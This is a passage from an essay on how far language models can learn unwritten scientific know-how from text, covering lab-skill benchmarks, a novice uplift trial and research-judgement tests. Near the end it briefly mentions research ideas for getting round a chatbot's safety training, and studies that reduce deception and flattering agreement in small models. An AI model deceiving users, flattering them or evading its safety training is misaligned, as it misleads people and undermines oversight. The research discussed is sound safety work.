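flips, which comes to about 121 here (Treutlein and colleagues put the minimum at 122). The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but by comparing the probabilities they gave to "0.8", the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 models had trained on. So the models had combined evidence from a large number of flips. If the coins had been 80% and 75%, the number needed would have risen to about 455. The fainter the trace that a piece of knowledge leaves in text, the faster the amount of text needed to detect it grows.

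These experiments did not require the models to discover anything new. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris was, so it had to recognise a familiar place from distances. When the laser builders began, nobody had connected the length of the leads with failure, so no text contained that conclusion. The task closest to that situation trained models on outputs from two unnamed functions. The models picked out the right pair more often than chance, but their accuracy was still low.

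The researchers also provided thousands of clean examples for each hidden fact, and they thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-4, the larger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, which suggests that the ability grows with scale. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses this work alongside a finding by Betley and colleagues that models can describe a behaviour they have been trained to display. In that respect they sometimes do better than the physicist in Glasgow, who could judge the right amount of grease but not describe it.

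### Writing in the missing reasoning

Other researchers have tried to add the missing reasoning to the text itself. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, did this with Mistral 7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. After every token of a web page, the model generates several short passages of reasoning, called thoughts, and uses each one to help predict the next few tokens. If a thought makes the actual next tokens more probable than the other thoughts do on average, training makes similar thoughts more likely. The method doesn't need questions with known answers, because it scores the thoughts using the rest of the page.

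After training on technical web pages, but not on either test, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Thinking made little difference on most tokens, but it helped with hard ones, such as the name of the next theorem in a proof. In one example, a page was about to explain how to make magnesium nitride. The model generated a thought about the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen, which made it easier to predict that the next words would be about heating the metal.

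Zelikman and colleagues point out that in principle thoughts would not improve an ideal language model, which would already assign the right probability to every text. This fits the equations above. A thought adds no evidence about the world, but it gives the model more computation before it makes a prediction. Training rewards thoughts only for helping to predict the text, so they need not resemble what the writer was thinking.

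A year later, in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) added the unwritten reasoning to the training data. They describe human writing as the compressed result of a longer thought process, and model the text *X* as depending on the thoughts *Z*, with *p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X|Z)*. They split mathematical web pages into pieces of about eight sentences and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the background knowledge and reasoning behind each piece. They then continued pretraining TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the pages with these thoughts inserted.

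To find out what caused any gain, they trained the same small model on several other versions of the data. All started from the same 480 million tokens of web text except the fresh-text version, which used eight billion different tokens. Besides GSM8K, they tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The scores are percentages.

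| Training data | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU (science and maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.74 | 5.76 | 27.31 |
| Fresh pages, no repeats | 11.18 | 13.27 | 30.63 |
| Pages that GPT-4o-mini rephrased | 11.06 | 12.43 | 31.40 |
| Rephrased pages with reasoning added | 19.36 | 21.08 | 34.51 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.38 | 20.17 | 33.33 |
| Thoughts paired with the passages they explain | 25.38 | 33.59 | 35.87 |

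These scores are low because the model is tiny, but the differences between them are still informative. Training on pages paired with thoughts led to higher scores than training on a much larger supply of fresh text. This gives some support to the weak form of the claim about missing process, since the thoughts are an attempt at the reasoning that finished text leaves out.

Ruan and colleagues attribute their gains mainly to pairing each thought with its text, and the results support that for GSM8K. But a model that saw the thoughts beside unrelated passages still kept much of the improvement over training on repeated pages: about 85% on MATH, 70% on MMLU and half on GSM8K. Those thoughts could not explain the passages beside them, so much of the benefit must come from reading a large amount of clear step-by-step mathematics written by a stronger model. That benefit isn't evidence that anyone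 recovered how the original writers thought.

In another experiment they relied much less on the stronger model. After a small start on thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, TinyLlama proposed four thoughts for each piece of text, chose one, trained on the results, and repeated the process. It chose at random, with chances in proportion to the weights

$$w=\frac{p(Z)\,p(X\mid Z)}{q(Z\mid X)}$$

where *q(Z|X)* is the probability with which the model proposes that thought after seeing the text. The average of *w* over many proposals equals *p(X)*, the sum over all possible reasoning. Take invented numbers that are far larger than real ones. A thought with a prior probability of 2% that gives the text a probability of 30%, and that the model proposes 10% of the time, gets a weight of 0.06. Another with a prior of 1% that gives the text 60%, and that the model proposes 5% of the time, gets 0.12, so it is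 twice as likely to win.

Performance on MATH rose over three rounds, and the model beat one trained with the same amount of computation on the original pages alone. So a model can get more out of a text by reasoning about it, with only a little outside help at the start. Its GSM8K scores with a few worked examples in the prompt fell over successive rounds, but they stayed above those of models trained only on the original pages. The researchers suspect that so much mathematical text damaged its ability to handle ordinary language.

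Such a method would almost always infer the wrong story from the main text of the 2004 graphene paper. One possible story is that the group wanted a metal transistor and so looked for a way to make very thin films. This is plausible and predicts the paper well. The true story, involving the wrong graphite and tape from the litter bin, is far less probable beforehand and predicts the paper no better. Given only the paper, the method would be justified in choosing the first story. Medawar complained that papers present discoveries more logically than they happened, and a model that reconstructs the reasoning from the paper is likely to do the same.

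The method is also biased towards tidy reasoning. The model writes each thought after seeing the passage the thought leads to, so nothing prompts it to include wrong turns. Ruan and colleagues describe the generated thoughts as a stand-in for true human ones, and none of their tests compares them with a record of what the writers thought.

Later work has varied where the reasoning is placed. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher model inserts thoughts at suitable points inside a passage. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports better performance from adding an expert's simulated thoughts to the end of each document. These are the thoughts of a reader analysing a finished text. The prompt used to generate them includes an instruction to skip trivial details, which makes sense for mathematics but would be a bad instruction for experimental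 work, where details that look trivial, such as the length of a wire or the speed of a stirrer, can turn out to matter.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested whether inserted reasoning helps a model predict ordinary web text, which is what the equations above describe. Ruan and colleagues had not found that direct gain on mathematical pages. Kim and colleagues gave a small model 200 million tokens of general web text and had a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, write up to 32 pieces of reasoning per document, each linking what came before to what came after. With 32 pieces, the small model predicted unseen web pages as well as they would expect from a model trained on 1.80 times as much real text. The factor was 1.48 with 32 plain rephrasings of each document, and 1.64 when they joined those rephrasings into one long document,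 so some of the advantage of inserted reasoning probably comes from the longer documents.

The larger model had read far more than 200 million tokens, and may simply have passed on some of what it knew. Kim and colleagues discuss this worry. If a generating model learned only from the same text as its student, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies. Write *I(K; X)* for the amount of information that the text *X* carries about some unwritten knowledge *K*. Any new text *Y* that a model makes from *X* alone satisfies

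$$I(K;Y)\le I(K;X)$$

Rewriting can't add information about *K* that the original lacked. Kim and colleagues answer that models have still improved by training on their own rewrites and thoughts. In their tests, a student five times as large gained more from the generated text, though it should have gained less if it were only catching up with its teacher.

Both points can be true, because the theorem limits how much information a text contains, not how easy that information is to use. The product of two large primes contains all the information needed to find the primes, but a reader who is also given the primes is spared a very hard computation. Much of the reasoning missing from mathematical texts can likewise be worked out from what is written, since the steps between two lines of a proof follow from the lines themselves, but the stirring speed in Boston does not follow from anything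 in the published protocol.

### Tacit knowledge inside the model

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Céline Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that language models can hold tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Budding starts with the multiplication table, using it to raise the problem of how to tell whether a system that behaves as though it follows a rule actually does. W. V. Quine had raised this problem about Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state, since many different sets of rules fit the same speech. Davies answers it by looking at the causes inside the system.

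He sets three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must mean something.
- Causal systematicity: inputs that share a meaning must reach their outputs through a common internal cause, so that everything the system says about the Eiffel Tower's location, for example, depends on the same component. A system that has memorised each sentence separately fails this condition.
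- Syntactic structure: the inputs that share a meaning must also share some internal property that sends them to that component.

Davies thought neural networks would fail the last condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". Budding replies that a modern language model gives words with similar meanings similar internal representations, and that this is enough for the model to process them through the same mechanism.

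An experiment can show whether a system memorised sentences separately or produces them from a common cause, even when its normal behaviour can't. The experimenter changes the suspected component and checks which outputs change. If the sentences are separate memories, only one should change. Budding's evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who altered a small part of an older language model to link the Eiffel Tower to Rome instead of Paris. The model then usually put the tower in Rome even when prompts were worded differently, and its statements about other subjects mostly stayed the same.

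Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to other wordings, and some affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits worked about as well in other parts of the network as in the part where Meng and colleagues had located the fact, so the location of the common cause remains uncertain. Still, the approach is useful because researchers can examine and change a model's internals, which they can't do with a human scientist, and so can separate processes that produce the same text.

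Budding's conclusion is easy to misread, however, because Davies and Collins mean different things by "tacit knowledge". Collins calls knowledge tacit when people have not put it into words, whereas Davies calls it tacit when it guides a system's behaviour from the inside without being stored as a readable rule. The location of the Eiffel Tower is in many books, so it is explicit in Collins's sense, but a model can still hold it tacitly in Davies's sense. Meng and colleagues' edits therefore show how a model stores something that people wrote down many times. To find out whether models have also picked up things that people rarely write down, such as how long to keep adjusting an experiment before believing the result, researchers have to test those skills directly.

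## How much bench skill have models picked up from text?

A physicist who has learned to grease a silk thread can answer a colleague's questions about it, talk someone through it by phone, and hang the crystal with it. These abilities usually come together in a person, but a language model could have the first without the others. So a high score on questions about laboratory work is weak evidence that a model can help a beginner at the bench, and even weaker evidence that it could run the experiment.

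### Fluency without practice

People, too, can have the first ability alone. Collins calls this interactional expertise, an idea he developed with Robert Evans, a fellow sociologist at Cardiff. People gain it by talking with practitioners for years, without ever doing the work.

Collins and Evans tested the idea with imitation games, in which a judge questions two hidden people and tries to work out which one is pretending. As *Expertise revisited I* (2016) recounts, they began with colour-blind people posing as people with normal colour vision, and people without perfect pitch posing as people who have it. The colour-blind players were convincing, but those without perfect pitch weren't. Collins and Evans had predicted this, because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, while hardly anyone grows up among people with perfect pitch.

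Collins then took the test himself, after about thirty years studying gravitational-wave physicists. Jim Giles described the result in a 2006 *Nature* news report. A physicist in the field set seven questions, which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist both answered. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell them apart, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

That didn't enable him to do the physics. According to *Expertise revisited I*, his attempt to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis on his own was futile and ended in a heated argument with the physicists. But such fluency is useful in science. According to *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017), astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community learned its language and represented astrophysics there instead of continuing to practise it.

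A model trained on text is in a position similar to Collins's, except that he could ask physicists questions and a model has only what people happened to write. If bench scientists write enough about their problems, a model should be able to answer questions about them well, whether or not it could fix them.

### Scores on troubleshooting questions

In most tests of laboratory knowledge, the question describes an experiment that went wrong, and the model has to find the cause or suggest a fix. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains such questions about practical virology, and the virologists who took it answered only those in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of these experts, according to METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI reports results on two further sets of questions in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model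 Card* (2025).

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| *Virology Capabilities Test* | o3 scored 44% | Virologists averaged 22% |
| 350 virology questions with images, unpublished | All above 40% | Average of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty protocols, with written answers | All below 42% | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% |

The models beat people on virology but lost to them on protocols, and the form of the questions may explain part of the difference. The protocol questions were originally multiple choice, but OpenAI removed the choices, which made the questions harder and more realistic. These scores date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the gap on protocols may have closed.

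The protocol questions are also a poor test of unwritten knowledge because the right answers are already in print. The question writers took common published protocols, introduced a serious error, described the bad result and asked for the correction. A good score shows that a model knows what the protocol should contain, but the Berkeley and Boston groups had trouble with a step that both of their protocols already described.

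The virology questions were meant to get closer to practical experience, but high scores on them are also hard to interpret. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a model built for programming that scored about as well as human experts on 101 text-only questions from the virology test, but no better than other openly available models. Ordinary web text may contain a lot of practical virology, or the questions may be easier for someone who has read broadly and eliminates options carefully than for a busy specialist in a narrow field. Both could be true, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

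Newer tests use laboratories' own records. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* introduces a test of protocol troubleshooting that the software company Benchling made from thousands of real experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, describes 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw data. OpenAI created the tasks because everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, while older tests rely on charts that scientists selected for papers. The publication filter therefore affects those older tests too.

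In September 2026, the start-up Gamow Labs published another test of this type, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is different from an older set of questions called LAB-Bench. It uses 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, an agent, here a model that can open files and use tools, received everything the laboratory had on record at the time and had to commit to the next step. Graders then checked the answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

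GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with an uncertainty of seven or eight points either way. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. Reilly and colleagues report that the agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. However, one-sentence hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge.

This roughly fits the weak form of the claim, in which the model has the knowledge but the situation doesn't elicit it. But a hint also narrows the choice, so some of the improvement may come from that instead. The 40% figure doesn't mean that models are two-fifths as good as a scientist. Gamow Labs reworked any task that a model solved too easily, which pushes scores down, and another competent laboratory might have made a different decision.

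### What text conveys about touch, sound and colour

Many bench judgements, such as whether the grease band on the sapphire looks right, depend on the senses. To test how much of this knowledge language conveys, researchers have asked models the same questions that psychologists ask people.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people rated about 4,400 words. Some ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting what the word names is, and others covered how strongly people experience it through each sense or through actions of body parts such as the hand, foot and mouth. Models from OpenAI and Google agreed well with people on the first kind, less well on the senses, and very little on bodily action. Models also trained on images agreed more closely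 with people on the ratings related to vision.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) got more favourable results in an earlier study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave GPT models pairs of pitches, loudnesses, colours, consonants, tastes and timbres as text, and asked how similar the two items in each pair were. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six areas. The researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the colour judgements, and a spiral on which notes an octave apart lie close together from the pitch judgements. A version of GPT-4 that had trained on images did not do clearly better on the colour pairs.

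The two results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Marjieh and colleagues asked about relations between sensations that people have named and measured. For example, a model can work out from the numbers, without hearing anything, that a tone of 880 hertz is an octave above one of 440. Xu and colleagues asked, in effect, what part the body plays in dealing with a thing, which people rarely write down because every reader has a body. The right amount of grease is harder to learn from text than either, because it has no name and nobody has measured it.

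A prompt can also bring out sensory structure that a model has learned from text. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) told a text-only model to imagine seeing or hearing what a sentence described, and its internal representations became more similar to those of models trained on images or sound. This is still far from being able to recognise a contaminated culture by its smell.

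### Helping a novice at the bench

The best evidence on whether models can guide a person through laboratory work is a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory with a set of goals and no instructions. Half of them, chosen at random, had the internet with AI tools blocked. The others had the internet as well as the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters. Together, the tasks modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that laboratories routinely use for gene therapy. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

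Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost identical.

Few participants finished, but the trial still clearly shows that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices, or even a quarter of them, to complete this work in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 19% would finish without models and 40% with them. Specialists and skilled forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. If the true rate with models had been even 13%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes only about 2% of the time.

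But the trial can't exclude a moderate benefit. If the completion rate started at 6.6%, doubling the odds of finishing would raise it to about 12%, or nine or ten successes among 77 people. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few completions would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time and a tripling 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by about two and a half.

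After the planned analysis proved too weak, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. This is the most useful single number from the trial, but it treats five quite different tasks as examples of one thing, and the interval includes no effect.

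The measures of partial progress point the same way. People with models were further along at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner.

The 55% success rate among novices with only the internet is surprising, because growing cells without contaminating them is a standard example of craft that students learn from a mentor. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on why written instructions fall short, describes practitioners who can smell a spoiled culture before anything looks wrong under a microscope. Hong and colleagues say the result challenges the assumption that the task would be difficult without mentoring. Video may be part of the explanation, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful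 resource, ahead of any single model. Somatic tacit knowledge, the kind that depends on a trained body, may be easier to learn by watching and then practising than by reading.

Novices who had access to models found them less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without access became more convinced over the summer that a model would have helped. Heavier use of models did not predict success at growing cells, and 40% of the novices with access never uploaded a photograph to one.

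A later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks suggests that a lack of hands-on skill doesn't fully explain their failures, though many readers took the trial as proof that it was the real barrier. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the DNA assembly task, on which 12 of the 77 people with models succeeded. The original coding implied that 56 people had requested the right materials, so about a fifth of them succeeded and the rest seemed to have failed for lack of bench skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

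By their count the 77 people divide as follows:

- 17 never requested any materials.
- 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt.
- 4 had the right pieces but chose an unsuitable method.
- 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of these succeeded.

The success rate for people with a workable plan was 41%, about twice what the original coding implied. Choosing the pieces means reading sequences on a computer, and the models of the time often gave wrong advice about it. These failures did not involve tacit knowledge in Collins's sense.

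Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper limit. People with a good plan may have been more able or more persistent, and some of those with a bad plan would have failed at the bench anyway. If the 31 people with the wrong pieces or method had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 13 more successes, doubling the total. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so bench skill mattered, as did whatever else went wrong between the plan and the result.

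They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better, which suggests that a repeat of the trial would find a larger benefit. However, this evidence concerns the models' advice, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Earlier studies of novices at the bench had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time, so they can't substitute for one.

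Better advice might also need to be delivered differently. Olvera points out that a protocol may tell the reader to "pipette gently", when what counts as gentle depends on the liquid, the volume and the instrument. A novice who types a question about this must already have noticed that the movement of the thumb might matter. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), scientists who imagined AI help for hands-on work wanted to talk to it while their hands were busy and to see diagrams on a screen that stayed in view. Most preferred it to keep quiet until asked, unless they were about to make a critical error. To interrupt at the right moment, an assistant must be able to watch the work and recognize a mistake, which takes more than text.

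### Planning and doing physical work

In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025), Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who had previously machined parts for rocket engines, tested models' physical understanding without using a robot. He showed them pictures of a simple brass part and asked for a detailed plan for making it with a lathe and a milling machine. Most models missed obvious features or described ones that weren't there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the part's features much more accurately, but its plans would still have failed in a workshop.

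One fault concerned stiffness. The part was long and thin, and the plans ignored how it would bend away from the cutting tool or vibrate against it. For a round bar clamped at one end, with a sideways force *F* at the other, the tip moves by

$$\delta=\frac{FL^3}{3EI},\qquad I=\frac{\pi d^4}{64}$$

where *L* is the length that sticks out, *d* is the diameter and *E* is the stiffness of the metal. A bar that sticks out by ten times its diameter bends 37 times as much as one of the same thickness that sticks out by three. This formula is in any textbook on the strength of materials, and a model that had read so much would almost certainly be able to state it. What the plans lacked was the machinist's habit of looking at a drawing and worrying about it. The other main fault was that some of the suggested ways to hold the part were physically impossible.

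Karvonen blamed the shortage of written records, since machinists learn such things on the job and rarely document them. That is plausible, but a test with one part and one judge can't establish it, and poor vision or weak spatial reasoning could produce the same bad plans. The models he used are also several generations old. Still, the failure resembles that of the agents in *LabBench*, where models often knew something but didn't use it until someone pointed it out.

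To do bench work, a model needs a machine that handles materials. The most publicised example so far is a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory in Boston. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 small reactions that make a protein outside living cells, and robots carried them out in six rounds over six months. The cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the $698 that another laboratory had reported.

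People chose the problem, the measure of success and the limits on how the model could vary the recipe. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 a computer, tools for analysing data and access to the internet, where the rival laboratory's preprint was available. The team also switched to a better DNA template and better cell extract in that round, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the model. The results have not been peer reviewed, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, said in the article that the team hadn't known whether the model could make any protein.

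GPT-5 did useful experimental design, but it didn't need the hand skills that Collins studied, because engineers had already built them into the robots. Olvera notes that experts have to calibrate each new procedure in such a laboratory. Someone with a feel for the liquid has to find the right speed for drawing it up, and then the machine repeats it.

Developers also choose tasks that suit this arrangement. In an earlier project, GPT-5 worked over several rounds of experiments to improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA. OpenAI says it chose the method because it has a few well-controlled ingredients, a clear measure of success and results within a day or two, unlike work with living cells. These are sensible reasons, but tacit knowledge also matters least under roughly these conditions.

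Scientists' own reports suggest that AI has helped them mainly away from the bench. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey. Scientists used general language models mostly for analysis, coding and writing, and reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that of the 637 scientists surveyed, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a longer list of untested hypotheses than before. The sample came from online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, and Google has an interest in the subject.

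Experiments can be the bottleneck in research even if models have bench skill. If experiments take 60% of a project's time, a tool that did everything else instantly would shorten the project by only 40%, even if it knew as much about experiments as the best technician. Cells take time to grow, and robots are expensive. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that automation still covers a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

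Industry leaders see the same pattern. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences industry group. In the survey, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and reports, 21% in research analysis, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet lab. These answers add up to 89%, so each person probably named only one area. If so, the 1% means that almost nobody put the wet lab first.

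## Do models share researchers' judgement about what to pursue?

If experiments are now the slow part of research, as many scientists in Google's survey said, choosing the right ones matters more than thinking up extra ones. Researchers decide every day what to read, which idea to test first and when to give one up, on much less evidence than they would accept in a paper. Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, and the computer scientist Simon Thorne think language models can't share this judgement, because scientists acquire it in conversations that nobody writes down.

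### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, start from a survey in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor. The professor claimed that the standard detectors, in which laser light travels through evacuated tubes, could not detect the waves. One physicist admired the clear text and figures and said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further.

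When Collins asked why, they said they had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of achievement. The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations. The paper looked like a typical attack on relativity, a kind of paper they considered long out of date, and something about its style put them off. Collins himself added that years of training had taught them where to direct their attention.

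Collins and Thorne regard nearly all these reasons as collective tacit knowledge, which physicists pick up by talking within a small, closed group of experts. Models have no access to that talk. Collins has spent 45 years among these physicists and thinks he still lacks something that only an apprenticeship in physics as a whole would have given him.

Some of the reasons are less hidden than this suggests. Anyone can look up what an author has published or who cites whom, and so can a model with a search tool. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might stumble on similar criteria in written sources. They object that statistics drawn from text would rule out every radical idea from the start, whereas physicists occasionally consider one. Physicists considered Joseph Weber's claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed, partly because he had earned their respect.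 However, the physicists in the survey did not give the same consideration to an outsider without Weber's reputation, and one admitted that he might be missing an unknown Einstein.

Collins and Thorne tested models with puzzles. They don't report the obvious test, which would be to give models a mixture of fringe and mainstream papers and compare their choices with the physicists'.

### Goats after the apocalypse

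In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host opens a different box, shows a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, because the first choice is wrong that often.

In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online and the discussion had reached the training data, or because developers had put in the answer by hand, rather than because the models reasoned better. On their account, models seem to get cleverer because the written record improves.

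To test this, in April 2025 they wrote a version that nobody had discussed. In it, a few survivors of an apocalypse play the game, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the contestant may switch from box A to box B. All 20 models recommended switching. All ten people who answered the same question considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which hides one two times out of three.

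Collins and Thorne received 14 human answers and discarded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because the writers were disputing the original solution. Even if all four count against the humans, 10 out of 14 is very different from none out of 20. The 20 models were not very independent, since ten came from OpenAI or Google. The question also doesn't say what the contestant wants, so advising a switch isn't exactly a mistake, but the models missed a cue that people took to be the point of the question.

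One of Collins and Thorne's own trials counts against their explanation. Collins tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, leaving a trail. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Probably no one had written about this version, so the model had learned something more general than the answer about glass doors. Collins and Thorne call its success a puzzle.

They expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, once people have discussed it. But a model that had become better at noticing such cues would solve it too, so success would not show which explanation was right. To find out, somebody would have to keep a stock of unpublished puzzles and give fresh ones to older and newer models.

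Collins and Thorne also claim more broadly that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written record doesn't discuss. Mathematics is the best test of this so far. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August 2026, AI agents were solving several of Erdős's open problems a month, and Claude had improved a longstanding bound on the Riemann zeta function. Nobody had published those answers, so models can't have got them by reading.

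Collins and Thorne allow an exception for what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example and see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute there. Mathematics arguably fits the description too, since people agree on what counts as a proof. So the 2026 results refute the broad claim, but not the narrower claim that models lack judgement where researchers still disagree about which questions and methods are good.

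### Predicting which ideas will work

One part of that judgement is predicting how an experiment will turn out. Luo and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published the year before. They made a second version of each abstract with altered results, then asked language models and neuroscientists to pick the real one. The models were right 81% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63%. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, which suggests they used the background and methods and weren't just spotting odd wording.

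But choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than choosing an experiment. Because the abstracts come from published papers, a model can also score well partly by knowing what kind of result gets published.

A 2025 test by Wen and colleagues comes closer to the choices that researchers make. They gave models and people pairs of ideas from AI research, such as two methods of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had performed better. The 1,585 pairs came from papers published after their base model's training data ended. On the pairs about language processing, 25 human experts were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that could search for papers, and that the team had trained further on 6,000 other pairs, was right 64% of the time on the language-processing pairs and 77% on the full set.

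Models without the further training did no better than chance, even with the same search tools. So prompting didn't bring out this judgement, but a modest amount of training on published outcomes did. This supports the weak form of the claim about the written record. The trained models' accuracy fell to about 64% on unpublished ideas, which had not yet been through the publication filter.

The experts' score also matters, because if specialists can't tell which of two ideas will work, a model that shared their judgement perfectly couldn't either. Researchers usually deal with this by trying several ideas, and models can try many more.

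### Many cheap ideas against a few careful ones

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattering agreement with the user. For each behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents searched for a training method that would reduce it. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

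The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so doing well on a single test was not enough. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

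For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. For three of the seven behaviours, none of the researchers' ideas both scored above zero and kept the model's general abilities intact. A second attempt might have fixed this. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it.

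An agent could also win this way with worse judgement than the researchers. Suppose that one in five of the researchers' ideas would reach some high mark, but only one in 50 of the agents'. With about four ideas for each behaviour, the researchers have a 59% chance of reaching the mark at least once. With 150 attempts, the agents have a 95% chance:

$$1-0.8^{4}\approx 0.59,\qquad 1-0.98^{150}\approx 0.95$$

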